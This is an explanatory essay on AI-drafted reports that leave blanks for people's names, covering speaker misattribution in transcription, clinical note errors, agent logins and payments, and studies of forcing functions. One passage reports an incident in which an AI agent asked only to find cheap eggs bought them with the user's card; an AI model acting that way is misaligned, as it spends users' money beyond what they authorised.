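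Real interviews show the same weakness. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, used 53 interview transcripts in which people discussed their use of AI. They selected these from a public collection of 1,250 by applying an identification method from earlier work and keeping only transcripts where verifiable evidence pointed to a particular person or a small group. After Presidio, a widely used tool, had removed names and similar details, AI models with web access still identified 26 to 40 of the 53 speakers, depending on the model. When software also rewrote the revealing parts of what people had said, the models identified only 0 to 7.

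Li and colleagues found that about 96% of the material a researcher might want was still recoverable after Presidio, compared with 72% to 76% after the rewriting. For an insurer, the lost material might include the bus stop, which explains how the witness could see the junction.

PromptGraph puts this trade into a formula. Gu and colleagues divide a text into short phrases and give each phrase i a privacy score P_i, which is high if the phrase is an obvious identifier or makes something sensitive easier to infer. Each pair of related phrases also gets a score I_ij for how much one helps in understanding the other. The program then looks for the set S of phrases to mask that makes

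F(S) = Σ P_i − λ Σ I_ij

as large as possible. The first sum runs over the masked phrases, and the second over every pair in which at least one phrase is masked. The number λ sets how much weight usefulness gets. To take invented figures, suppose "Mill Road" has a privacy score of 0.5, and its only strong connection, worth 0.8, is to Doyle's speed, because the speed limit depends on the road. With λ at 1, masking the road would change the total by 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so the name of the road stays. With λ at 0.5 the change is 0.5 − 0.4 = +0.1, and the program masks it. The formula doesn't settle how much privacy a witness should have, since somebody still has to choose λ, but it does make the choice explicit.

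### Faces, passwords and payments

In all these systems, software hides a value and later looks it up again. Other gaps exist because a company has decided that its model should not supply or handle certain information, whether or not it could. An early example dates from 2023, when OpenAI first let ChatGPT users upload pictures and trained the model to decline most requests to identify a person from a photograph. A model with this restriction could describe a picture of the junction as showing a woman in a green coat beside a bus stop, and leave her name to the handler. With no key to consult, the handler has to recognise Amsel or find out who was there, and could easily make a mistake if a second woman were at the bus stop. The restriction also protects less than masking does, because the company that runs the model still receives her face.

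Passwords are a more settled case, although the rules have changed quickly. According to OpenAI's instructions in July 2026, the remote browser that ChatGPT's agent operates did not accept passwords or complete payments, and a task would stop if a site required either. On 25 August, OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) announced the current sign-in form, where the user enters a password and, if the site requires one, a security code. The agent continues once the user has signed in.

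After the user logs in, the agent continues in the signed-in account. The session may stay open until the user deletes the browser's data, so that later tasks don't require another login. Notebookcheck discusses the feature under the heading "The password is not the problem", which seems right, because the gap keeps the password from the model but doesn't limit what the agent can read or change in the account.

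Before typing anything, the user has to check that the page is genuine. A genuine website rejects a mistyped password, but a user who gives away the correct password on a counterfeit page may see no error. The page's appearance doesn't prove that it is genuine, so the user should check the address and consider whether the task had any reason to lead there. OpenAI's form lets the user inspect the address first.

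Even with the right password on the right site, someone with a personal and a business account at the same bank could easily send the agent into the wrong one. For the browser built into ChatGPT's desktop app, OpenAI advises users to check the website before approving access, and to review which account is active when they let the agent use their own Chrome profile. The protection fails completely if the user replies to the agent's request by typing the password into the conversation, where the model will read it. In its guidance on using websites' own tools, OpenAI tells people never to do this. When other sensitive information is about to leave the app, ChatGPT has to state what it will send, where and why, and ask again at that moment, even if the user approved the task earlier. In the Atlas browser, OpenAI has the agent pause on certain sensitive sites to make sure the user is watching.

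Payment methods have moved further from the original blank. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (13 November 2026) describes a way for agents to pay without having the user's card details, available at first to Pro subscribers in the United States. The user saves a card once, and the agent uses a substitute for the card number at checkout. This resembles pseudonymisation, except that the shop never sees the original either.

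The user therefore has no number to type and has only to give consent. According to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes, the user reviews the merchant, the items, the total and the chosen card, and approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. This prevents mistyped card numbers, but the scan shows only who approved the purchase, and a person can approve it without having read the total. For bookings, the user should check the date too, since a hotel room for the wrong weekend can have the right price and merchant. Approval doesn't guarantee that the order went through, so the last thing to check is the merchant's confirmation.

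Even this request for consent may not last. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more of their purchasing over time. Forestell, a Visa executive, told the Associated Press (2026) that an agent could start by asking its user to approve each purchase and, after a thousand approvals, might ask whether the user would like it to stop checking.

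In one incident from the collection that Wang and colleagues analysed, a journalist asked Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent, to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood. He wanted a list of options, but the agent bought a dozen for about $31 and charged them to his card.

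## How does the wrong person end up in the blank?

The finished report in the collision case can end up with a false statement about somebody in at least six ways, even though the claims handler has a list that links every label to a name. Four of these can happen before the handler opens the draft, and then copying the names perfectly from the list doesn't help. The other two happen while the handler is filling in the blanks.

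### Mistakes already in the draft

Suppose Janet Doyle mentioned in her interview that her sister, Joan Doyle, had crashed the same car twice. Software that matches people by surname could label both sisters [PERSON_1], and the model would then write that [PERSON_1] had crashed the car twice before. The list has only Janet's name for that label, so a handler who copies it correctly will attribute Joan's two crashes to Janet. An early version of Beskorovainyi's program merged a landlord and a tenant into one party in the same way.

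The reverse mistake is to split one person into two. Lund never learned Doyle's name, so in his interview he called her "the woman in the blue car". If the model doesn't connect this phrase with [PERSON_1], it may create a [PERSON_4] who was driving too fast. The list has no [PERSON_4], so the handler has to work out who she was. A wrong answer could put a third car at the junction or make Amsel a driver.

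Police reports show how crowded such texts can become. Srbinovska, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology for Policing*, used software to replace the names in 450 property crime reports from Rochester, New York, with labels such as [PERSON_1]. The average report contained 16 of these labels. A second program then worked out who had done what. If the list of labels shows two unknown suspects in a case, the program must treat them as different people. This rule stops the program from merging two burglars into one, but it can't help if the list has already merged them. It would also keep one burglar listed as two people if two witnesses had described him differently.

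The program identified who carried out an action in only 29.8% of the 6,686 events it found, but identified the person or thing affected in 78.8%. Srbinovska and colleagues attribute the difference to the reports, which often name the stolen or damaged object more explicitly than the culprit. In such cases, a placeholder for the culprit couldn't be filled from the report.

People also struggled with these texts. Six reviewers each read five of the redacted reports and answered questions about them. When asked which part each person had played, they reached a clear majority view for only two of the five. No comparison group read the original versions, so it's impossible to tell whether the labels caused the confusion or the reports were unclear to begin with.

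Ambiguous pronouns can cause errors even when every label is right. Lund might have said, "There was the other driver, and a woman at the bus stop, and she was looking at her phone." The remark makes Amsel a weaker witness if he meant her, but it could decide the claim if he meant Doyle. If the model writes "[PERSON_1] was looking at her phone", it has already chosen between them, and the draft doesn't show that the pronoun was ambiguous. Writing "[INSERT name] was looking at her phone" instead leaves the choice to the handler, who may not choose any better but at least knows there is a choice to make.

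The last of these mistakes is assigning a statement to the wrong speaker. Suppose Lund took the insurer's call on speakerphone and his wife, who had been at home when the cars collided, remarked from across the room that she'd had two glasses of wine at lunch. If the transcription software detects only one speaker, the draft will have [PERSON_2] drinking wine before he drove. The handler looks up [PERSON_2] in the list and correctly enters "Peter Lund", but the sentence is still false because it was his wife who drank the wine, and checking the list more carefully would not fix that.

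### Mistakes at the handoff

Other errors start from a correct draft. The handler has forty files open, and one of them concerns another collision on Mill Road. Most masking software restarts its numbering for each case, so that file also has a [PERSON_2]. If the handler uses that file's list by mistake, every label has a match and nothing looks wrong. Clinicians have long made a similar mistake by working in the wrong patient's record, and some hospitals make them retype the patient's identifiers before they can order a treatment. Labels that include the claim number would probably prevent many of these mix-ups, because a label from one file would have no match in another.

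A handler can also guess, and the easiest guess is the most familiar name. Suppose a lorry drowned out part of Amsel's interview and the draft reads "[INSERT name] shouted at the other driver". Lund has made three claims in two years and was rude on the phone each time, so the handler thinks of him and types "Lund" without replaying the recording. The handler's guess may be harder to challenge than a machine's, because anyone who asks will learn that a person supplied the name.

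Researchers have much less evidence about these two errors than about the ones software makes. They can run a program on a recording and count its mistakes, but to study a handler's guesses they need real people, a realistic workload and an answer key.

### How often does software confuse speakers?

The most relevant test of speaker errors appeared in November 2026. In *From Weapons to Events*, Mustafa and Husain (2026) collected 27 recordings, totaling 118 minutes, from the body-worn cameras of 16 British police forces to see whether current AI could help people review such footage. The system they built has not been used by police, and nobody tested how well reviewers would catch its mistakes.

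They compared four pipelines, or chains of programs that turn a recording into a list of events and a transcript. Three were built around general models that accept both pictures and sound: Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni. The fourth was the researchers' own hybrid, which uses separate programs for the pictures and the sound. In all four, OpenAI's GPT-5 then put the results into a common format without seeing the recording.

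The transcript labels each utterance as coming from an officer, a member of the public or someone else. Two people corrected a reference transcript by hand, and the researchers counted how many of its utterances each pipeline labeled with the right role. The table shows the share without the right role next to the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words.

| Pipeline | Word error rate | Utterances misattributed |
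|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 5.7% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.9% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 12.5% | 36.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 13.7% | 47.6% |

The hybrid got nearly all the words right but failed on more than a quarter of the utterances. Someone who checked its transcript for odd or garbled wording would find little to correct and might easily trust the speaker labels too.

However, the scoring rule counts more as "misattributed" than lines given to the wrong person. It also includes utterances that a pipeline missed altogether and those it labelled "unknown" when the human annotators could tell who was speaking, even though leaving the speaker open is far less harmful than naming the wrong one. When two people talk at once and the pipeline produces a single line, at least one of their utterances counts as misattributed. The hybrid's word error rate is so low that missing speech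 alone can't explain most of its errors unless the missed utterances were very short. But the published figures don't show how many of the errors would attribute words to the wrong person.

In another respect the measure is lenient, because it scores only roles. Doyle, Lund and Amsel would all count as members of the public, so a transcript that swapped the two drivers throughout would get full marks. The test therefore doesn't measure the error that matters most in the collision report.

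The recordings are also unusual. News outlets published 24 of the 27, often because something violent or controversial had happened, and an insurer's telephone interviews would be much calmer. Mustafa and Husain ran each pipeline only once and give no margins of error. Google has since released newer models than the one they tested. The results are good evidence that speaker labels can fail badly in noisy, fast-moving scenes, but they can't be used to predict how a particular product will perform.

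*Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (Vishnoi, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower figure from a different test, with 9.7% of words assigned to the wrong speaker. Its system uses one program to separate the voices, another to transcribe the words, and a third to assign each word to whoever was speaking at that moment. Only four of the eight recordings came from police body cameras, and the rest included a parliamentary debate and a television interview. The transcription score was calculated from just 484 words, so the results may come from a small part of the half-hour of sound.

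The counting method probably explains some of the difference too. Counting words gives most weight to long speeches, where software has more of the voice to analyze, while counting utterances gives a one-word answer as much weight as a long speech. In an interview about a collision, short answers ("No, she did") may decide the claim. Vishnoi and colleagues also scored only words that the system had transcribed. The program that separates the voices failed to detect 23% of the speech, and undetected speech can disappear from the transcript without counting as misattributed.

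Also, their system only sorts voices into numbered speakers. The evaluation software matched these numbers to the real people in whichever way gave the best score. In practice, somebody has to decide that Speaker 1 is Doyle, and an insurer who gets this wrong will have every line of the interview under the wrong name. The 9.7% therefore leaves out the step where a person fills in the blank.

The system also assigns words that fall between two speakers' turns to the nearest speaker, and labels them "UNK" only if there is no suitable one. This keeps the transcript tidy, but it fills in a doubtful answer where the designers could have left a gap.

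### Who else was in the room?

The clearest real examples come from medicine. Many doctors now use software that listens to an appointment and drafts the clinical note. For *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, about their edits to drafts from one such product, Abridge. Seventeen of them said they edited to keep the record accurate, and some of the errors they described were about people.

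In one case, the draft recorded a spouse's transplant status as the patient's own. In another, a nurse came into the room to discuss a chemotherapy order for a different patient, and the note included that conversation. Clinicians also reported misspelt names, wrong pronouns, and symptoms that someone other than the patient had described. These errors tended to occur when relatives, staff or interpreters were present. One clinician said the draft presented the doctor's diagnosis "as if the patient said it".

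The transplant case works like the remark about the wine. The patient's name at the top of the note was presumably correct, and so was the fact that someone had had a transplant or needed one, but the link between them was false. Such an error could affect treatment, since a doctor who believes a patient has a transplanted organ will choose drugs accordingly.

Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, explains how these errors arise. The software converts sound into text, groups stretches of speech by voice, and links each voice to a role such as clinician or patient. A language model then writes the note from the labelled transcript alone. If the labels are wrong, the note can attribute correctly transcribed words to the wrong person. The clinician's question "Any chest pain?" can become a patient's report of chest pain, and a father's heart attack can become the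 patient's own. The finished note no longer includes the question mark or the mention of the father, the clues that would have exposed the mistake.

The interviews can't show how common this is. Guo and colleagues asked 30 volunteers at one institution, most of them frequent users of the software, to describe errors they had caught. Five mentioned misattributions that had made a patient's history wrong, but the others may have had such errors and not noticed or mentioned them. The drafts also had no placeholders for the clinicians to fill. They show that a text can already contain errors when it reaches a person, and adding placeholders would not have removed the error about the spouse's transplant.

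### Why are these errors so hard to see?

Someone who doesn't know the case can spot a misspelt drug or an impossible date, but not that "Peter Lund had two glasses of wine at lunch" names the wrong person, because it is a sensible sentence about a real person in the file. Kuhn points out that a note can read naturally even when a wrong attribution has changed its clinical meaning, and that fluent writing may discourage readers from checking closely enough to find the error.

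Filling in the blanks may make matters worse. A hard stop lets the report through once every name is filled in. By then, a handler who has carefully looked up [PERSON_2] and found the right name might feel that they have checked the whole statement, when they have checked only the name.

To find the error, a reviewer needs the source and a reason to check it. The clinicians in Irvine had been in the room, so they could remember whose transplant it was. The claims handler never spoke to Lund and would have to listen to the recording. A supervisor who approves the finished report may not have access to that recording. Mustafa and Husain cite a year-long trial in London in which 814 police officers recorded more than 12,000 hours of footage. Officers reported that prosecutors and other investigators often could not view it.

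The people a false attribution concerns are usually best placed to spot it. Lund would know at once that he hadn't been drinking, but he might not see the report until the insurer had turned down his claim. Mustafa and Husain make a similar point about policing, where the people in the footage rarely see the recording or what software produces from it. The record could attribute another person's threats to a suspect, or somebody else's statement to a witness.

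Links to the source are only a partial safeguard. In the police-video study, every event and utterance has a timestamp, so a reviewer can go straight to the right moment. The researchers warn that such a reference can also make a wrong statement look as if it had been checked. And a reviewer who listens to the right ten seconds of the call may still not be able to tell Lund's wife from a stranger, or learn that she was at home at the time.

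### Would steadier labels help?

One remedy is to make the software keep track of speakers throughout a recording. *OmniEye* (Keita, Srbinovska and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for reviewing body-camera footage, developed with the Rochester police. The system processes video in 30-second windows, so without some form of memory, the officer who is Speaker 1 in one window could easily become Speaker 2 in the next. To prevent this, it keeps a register of the people seen or heard so far, with a label such as OFFICER_1 or DISPATCH and a description of how each one looks and sounds, and gives the register to the model with each new window.

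This should make it less common for one person to get two labels. It also makes corrections easier, because a handler who discovers that [PERSON_2] is really Lund's wife can change the label once instead of going through every line. But a stable label can be consistently wrong. If the model confuses two voices in the first window, the register carries the mistake into every later window, and readers are less likely to notice it because the transcript contains fewer contradictions.

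OmniEye can also check a draft transcript against the original audio. The rules for this optional check forbid invented dialogue and require the mark [INAUDIBLE] wherever the words are unclear, as well as particular care with spoken identifiers such as addresses. The mark is a placeholder for an uncertain fact. It would have helped somewhat with Amsel's interview and the lorry, if the handler had replayed the recording or left the mark in place.

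But [INAUDIBLE] marks doubt about the words, and the remark about the wine was audible. The transcript needed a mark for doubt about the speaker, such as [SPEAKER UNCLEAR]. Mustafa and Husain did tell the three general models to use "unknown" when they lacked the evidence to assign a role, and to include a confidence level and note any overlapping speech. The common format for the results kept the roles but discarded the confidence levels and notes, so doubtful and certain labels would have looked the same to a reader of the final transcript. An insurer could lose its warnings in the same way whenever one program passes a transcript to another.

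It is not known whether OmniEye's speaker labels are accurate. Keita and colleagues processed 1,000 recordings and had two people judge how urgently someone should review 500 of the 30-second windows, but the judges did not assess who was speaking. They often disagreed about urgency, with one considering 278 windows worth reviewing and the other only 59. The police department has not yet put the system into daily use. The register and the mark for inaudible speech are sensible designs, but they still need to be tested by counting wrong speakers with and without them.

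When an officer changes an entry in OmniEye, the system keeps the model's original version and records who made the change and when. If the insurer did the same, it could later establish whether the model had written the wrong label or the handler had entered the wrong name. Most of the errors in this section look identical in the finished text, so nobody can trace their source without the draft.

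Labels can also mislead when they assign someone a role. Two of the recordings in the police-video study show officers restraining a person who turns out to be the victim. Labeling that person [SUSPECT] would have been wrong from the start, so a neutral label such as [PERSON_1] is better. For the same reason, numbered labels are better than [DRIVER AT FAULT] in the collision report. Speakers can also reduce confusion by saying more aloud. Some of the clinicians in Irvine had learned to describe what a patient was pointing at so that the software would record it, and an interviewer could ask who else was on the line and address each person by name.

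### The right names on the wrong list

There seems to be no well-documented case in which an AI system deliberately left out someone's identity and a person then filled in the wrong one. This is only mildly reassuring, because somebody would have to compare the finished text with both the draft and the source to find such an error.

People have drawn wrong conclusions about identities that an institution withheld. In February 2026 the American congressman Ro Khanna named six men whose names the Justice Department had blacked out in its files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and told the House of Representatives that officials had been hiding them. CBS News reported that four of the six came from a list of 20 names whose purpose was unclear and which did not appear to contain any allegations. A few days later Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, wrote that the FBI had picked some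 of the men at random for a line-up years earlier. He was probably referring to those four.

A government department withheld these names, so the case is not evidence about AI. But it adds to the routes described above, because the names themselves were correct. The reason they were on the list was missing, so four men who may have had no connection with Epstein appeared to be under suspicion. The insurer's key could cause the same problem. If it gives the name behind [PERSON_4] but not why that person is in the file, a handler may list a neighbour who rang to ask about the noise as a witness to the crash.

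## Does having to fill a blank make people check more carefully?

Designers hope that people who fill a blank will check the missing fact more carefully and read the rest of the draft more closely. These two effects need separate evidence, because a handler could carefully look up Doyle's speed and still miss that the draft has Lund turning left when he said "right".

No published experiment seems to have measured both effects with real blanks in AI drafts. But researchers have tested several related designs, and hospitals have run a large trial in which people had to type in an identity.

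### Making people think before they accept

The hope that filling in a blank will make people check more carefully rests largely on reasoning from medicine. Doctors often misdiagnose patients despite having the necessary knowledge, because of bias or because they put the information together badly. Checklists, compulsory pauses and instructions to rule out an alternative are meant to prevent such errors. Each is a cognitive forcing function, a design step that makes people think before they can accept an answer.

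Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to people who take advice from AI in *To Trust or to Think*. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a lower-carbohydrate replacement that tasted similar. A simulated AI gave wrong advice on a quarter of the questions. In the ordinary versions of the task, people immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation. The forcing versions made them answer first and then revise, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. Another version had no AI. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

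| | All questions | Questions where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Forcing function | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing functions more than tripled the share of right answers, and the share of people who followed the bad suggestion fell from 64% to 48%. Across all the questions, however, the forcing functions made no real difference, probably because people also rejected some of the AI's good advice.

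All three forcing functions eventually let people see the AI's answer. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), a paper on decision support, says that what they share is withholding the decision at first while giving people information to think about. A gap never reveals the answer, so someone filling a blank is closer to the participants who had no AI. Those participants did far better than the others on the questions the AI got wrong, though they still got half of them wrong. But the averages imply that where the AI was right, people working alone picked the right ingredient only about 40% of the time, compared with roughly 70% for those who saw its suggestion at once. A blank therefore helps where the AI would have been wrong, but can do harm where it would have been right.

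People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that protected them best from the AI's errors. An insurer that judged its placeholders by how much handlers liked them could easily drop a version that worked. The benefit varied with how much people enjoy demanding mental work. Among those who enjoy it more, the share who got both parts of the task right despite wrong advice rose from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, it rose from 3% to 6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

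### Planted errors in a writing task

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (January 2026) ran an experiment that came closer to checking pages of prose, which is very different from choosing an ingredient. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or tidying up council meeting minutes. Each task came with an AI-generated plan and a draft that followed it. Three of the plans contained a seeded error, a mistake planted to measure whether people catch it. One plan had a wrong step, another lacked a necessary step, and another included irrelevant steps. The drafts carried these errors over.

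Everyone first judged whether the plan and draft were ready to use. What happened next depended on the group:

- 60 people just clicked "Proceed".
- 45 people had to pick a step in the plan and identify what the AI had assumed in proposing it, either by choosing an option or by writing their own answer.
- 50 people had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed.
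- 59 people did both exercises.

All participants then judged the draft again and wrote feedback on it. The researchers used this feedback to check whether participants had identified the planted error or, in the two tasks without one, had correctly accepted the draft.

The people who had looked for assumptions accepted faulty drafts least often, and those who had considered what might fail accepted them most often, a statistically significant difference. However, no group differed significantly from the people who had just clicked "Proceed", so the results don't show whether the exercises helped. People found doing both exercises the most helpful, but it didn't significantly improve their results.

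The appendix makes the findings harder to interpret. After adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, Ghosh and colleagues report an accuracy of 33% for the assumptions group, 42% for the combination, 52% for "Proceed" and 58% for the what-if group, which reverses the unadjusted order. People were also less accurate on the tasks with planted errors before the adjustment, but more accurate on them after it. The statistical model may have counted wrong answers as right ones, in which case 33% would be an error rate and the assumptions group would still have done best. But Ghosh and colleagues don't mention this possibility, and they describe the two sets of results as consistent. Their significance tests also give conflicting results on whether the assumptions group differed from the "Proceed" group. Until someone resolves these conflicts, the experiment is weak evidence for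 either side.

Interviews with twelve other people, who did some of the tasks while thinking aloud, are more informative about whether people read the surrounding text. The exercises led some of them to read parts of the plan they had skipped, and they often went back to source material they had barely looked at. In the main experiment, too, people who had to examine one assumption typically examined several. A compulsory step can evidently lead people to read beyond it. But this may not apply to blanks, because a handler can copy "Peter Lund" from a list without reading the sentence it belongs to, whereas people can hardly answer a question about the AI's assumptions without reading the plan.

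Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) found a clearer result in *Engaging with AI*. Reflective questions from the AI made people more likely to follow its correct suggestions and less likely to follow its wrong ones. Visual explanations made no significant difference. As in the writing experiment, people were judging answers the AI had already given, so neither study tested the effect of filling in a blank.

### Typing in a patient's identity

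The best evidence on the effect of the blank itself comes from hospitals that make clinicians retype a patient's identifiers to avoid ordering treatment for the wrong person. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, ran a randomised trial with 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions between December 2010 and June 2011. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact* page, one group ordered as usual, another had to click once to confirm an alert showing the patient's name, gender and age, and the third met a hard stop that blocked the order screen until they re-entered the patient's initials, gender and age.

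Orders for the wrong patient are hard to count because people rarely report them. Adelman and colleagues looked for a pattern in hospital records. If a clinician places an order, cancels it within ten minutes, and places it for a different patient within the next ten, the first order was probably for the wrong person. The researchers investigated 223 of these "retract-and-reorder" events and confirmed that 170 (76%) were wrong-patient orders. By this measure, clinicians at four hospitals placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009. Voluntary reports had suggested about nine a year for an average hospital.

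The single click reduced the odds of such an event by 16% (95% confidence interval 2% to 28%), and re-entering the details reduced them by 40% (29% to 50%). The trial therefore gives good evidence that making people enter an identity prevents more errors than asking them to confirm one. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) reports that entering it took 6.6 seconds per session. It also describes a later test at SBH Health System in the Bronx, where clinicians had to enter the patient's initials and year of birth. Near misses fell by 35% during an eight-week trial period.

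Other hospitals have reduced these errors without making anyone type. *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System* (Green, Hripcsak and colleagues, 2015) studied five emergency departments where clinicians had to confirm the patient's identity after a compulsory 2.5-second delay. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* (Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues, 2020) studied a department that displayed the patient's photograph at the top of the record. *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024) studied photographs in the records of children in hospital. All three studies counted retract-and-reorder events.

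| Study | What the clinician had to do | Reduction in events | Type of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adelman and colleagues | Click once | 16% | Randomised |
| Adelman and colleagues | Enter initials, gender and age | 40% | Randomised |
| SBH Health System | Enter initials and year of birth | 35% | Before and after |
| Green and colleagues | Wait 2.5 seconds, then confirm | 30% at first, 24.8% after two years | Before and after, with a parallel comparison |
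| Salmasian and colleagues | Nothing extra (photograph shown) | 28%, or 43% after adjustment | Orders with and without a photograph |
| Rzewnicki and colleagues | Nothing extra (photograph shown) | 40% after adjustment | Orders with and without a photograph |

The photographs did about as well as typing, so typing itself may not matter. Salmasian and colleagues didn't assign photographs at random, and the most seriously ill patients were less likely to have one, so the comparison is less reliable than Adelman's trial. But staff at SBH said the request for initials made them realise they had the wrong patient before they had typed anything. Much of the benefit may come from making people look at who the patient is. Typing may be a dependable way of getting them to look, because it's hard to type while looking at something else but easy to click.

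Making people's names easier to tell apart may help too. Hospitals often give newborns temporary names such as "Babygirl Jackson". When Adelman's team tried names that included the mother's first name, such as "Wendysgirl Jackson", the odds of a near miss in a newborn intensive care unit fell by 36%. This was a before-and-after comparison in a single unit, but it's a reason to prefer labels in a draft that look different.

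The measure counts only errors that clinicians notice and correct within minutes, so it would also fall if they made just as many mistakes but noticed fewer of them. This is unlikely to be the main explanation, because staff at SBH described cancelling the session and choosing the right patient. The number of unnoticed errors remains unknown.

A few seconds per order also add up. In the departments that Green and colleagues studied, clinicians spent an average of 4.2 seconds on each confirmation, and preventing one retract-and-reorder event took nearly 1,300 confirmations, or 1.5 hours of doctors' time. Wrong-patient orders were already rare at 2.0 per thousand, and fell to 1.4. NEJM Journal Watch puts the extra time at about 2.1 minutes per shift. If handlers put a wrong name in one report out of fifty, preventing each error with the same few seconds per report would take far less time.

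These hospital systems differ from a gap in an AI draft in two important ways. First, clinicians usually know which patient they mean to treat, so entering the initials lets them compare the open record with the person they have in mind. A handler who never spoke to Lund has no such knowledge to compare with the list. Second, the clinicians typed details that were already in the record, as a check, whereas the finished text of the collision report depends on what the handler enters.

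The hospital studies provide no evidence on whether filling in a blank makes people check the surrounding text more carefully. None of them measured whether clinicians checked the dose more carefully after typing a patient's initials.

### When the AI answers part of the question

A few recent experiments come closer to the division of labour in a draft with gaps. In the most relevant one, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini broke each question into smaller ones, about nine on average, answered them, and rated its confidence in each answer. Where its confidence was below 0.8, a person recruited online had to supply the answer. This happened for about a fifth of the smaller questions on average. The model then combined all the answers into a final one.

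The researchers tried this on questions where the model had especially low confidence in its overall answer. Compared with people working without help, accuracy rose by 10 percentage points on factual questions that required a web search, by 25 points on questions about long texts, and by 18 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Accuracy did not change on three sets of questions about deception, and it fell by 41.7 points on GPQA, a set of science questions written for experts.

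These figures come from 122 test questions spread over eight sources, so a few answers could change any of them a lot. The 41.7-point loss, for example, could be five questions out of twelve. On long texts, people had to supply only 0.5% of the smaller answers, so most of the gain there probably came from the model and is poor evidence that blanks help. The web-search questions are a better test, since people had to supply nearly half of the smaller answers.

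The loss on GPQA may have occurred because the participants were not scientists and the method gave them the parts of each problem where the model's confidence was lowest. A system that leaves a blank wherever its confidence is low will tend to leave people the hardest facts, whether or not they can find them. In the collision report, the handler can replay the interviews, but someone without access to the recordings would have much the same difficulty as a layperson with a physics problem.

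On the deception questions, the smaller questions were about the wrong thing. People were supposed to judge whether an AI was behaving suspiciously in a conversation, but the model divided up the subject of the conversation instead. It produced questions about gardening advice, for example, and none about whether the AI was being deceptive, so even good answers didn't address the main question. The same could happen if the draft had a blank for Doyle's speed but confidently stated Lund's left turn in the next sentence.

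It is also unclear whether the blanks were empty. Xu and colleagues write in one place that participants saw the model's proposed answers, and in another that participants did not. People who saw a proposed answer were reviewing it rather than filling a gap.

The researchers also tested a more complete form of help, showing people the model's two most likely answers with short explanations. This raised accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance. People gained mostly by adopting good suggestions and showed little sign of catching bad ones.

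Withholding the AI's answer avoids overreliance on it but may not help people find the right one. In a fact-checking study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found that people relied too much on an AI's verdict when they saw it with the AI's evidence and reasoning, or with its confidence. When they saw only search results, this overreliance disappeared, but they did no better than people without help. Jain and colleagues suggest that participants may have ignored the search results. People could also ignore an interview passage placed beside a blank.

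De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, left out part of the explanation instead. In their study, 264 people received a suggested shortest route through a network, and 210 received suggested corrections to spelling and grammar. Some participants saw no explanation, some a full one and some a partial one. The partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions. This supports the idea that having to complete something makes people think, although participants could see the suggested answer from the start.

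### The shortest way past a blank

On a less hopeful account, people learn the quickest way to get past the blanks, focus on them at the expense of everything else, and assume that a completed form has been checked.

The quickest way to deal with "[INSERT speed]" is to type a number without checking it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefits, and that forcing functions work by changing the effort. If so, a blank has a limited effect, because the handler has to enter something, but replaying the recording takes as long as before and a guess takes two seconds. *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering* (2025) reports similar behaviour among learners given hints instead of answers, who preferred hints that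 made the answer easy to find over hints that encouraged reflection.

Habit could make this worse. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) describes an earlier study in which people relied more on an AI's wrong recommendations the longer they used it, even when the sessions were short and spread out. But that AI gave complete recommendations, so the study is as much a reason to withhold some answers as a warning about blanks. The hospital evidence is more encouraging. After two years, the compulsory pause in Green's study still prevented about four-fifths as many errors as it had at first. At SBH, clinicians familiar with the system took 4.0 seconds to enter the details, compared with 6.2 seconds initially. They may have become quicker at typing or less careful, and the times alone can't show which.

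The evidence on attention is mixed. The deception questions in Xu's experiment show that people can complete every part they are given and still miss the main problem, but the participants Ghosh and colleagues interviewed did go back to the sources. The difference may lie in what the step requires. If handlers can fill a blank only by listening to Lund describe the collision, they may hear him say "right", but if they can fill it from a list of names, they have no reason to open the recording. Designers don't always rely on blanks alone to get people to read the rest, and Axon also offers police departments absurd test sentences and mandatory edits.

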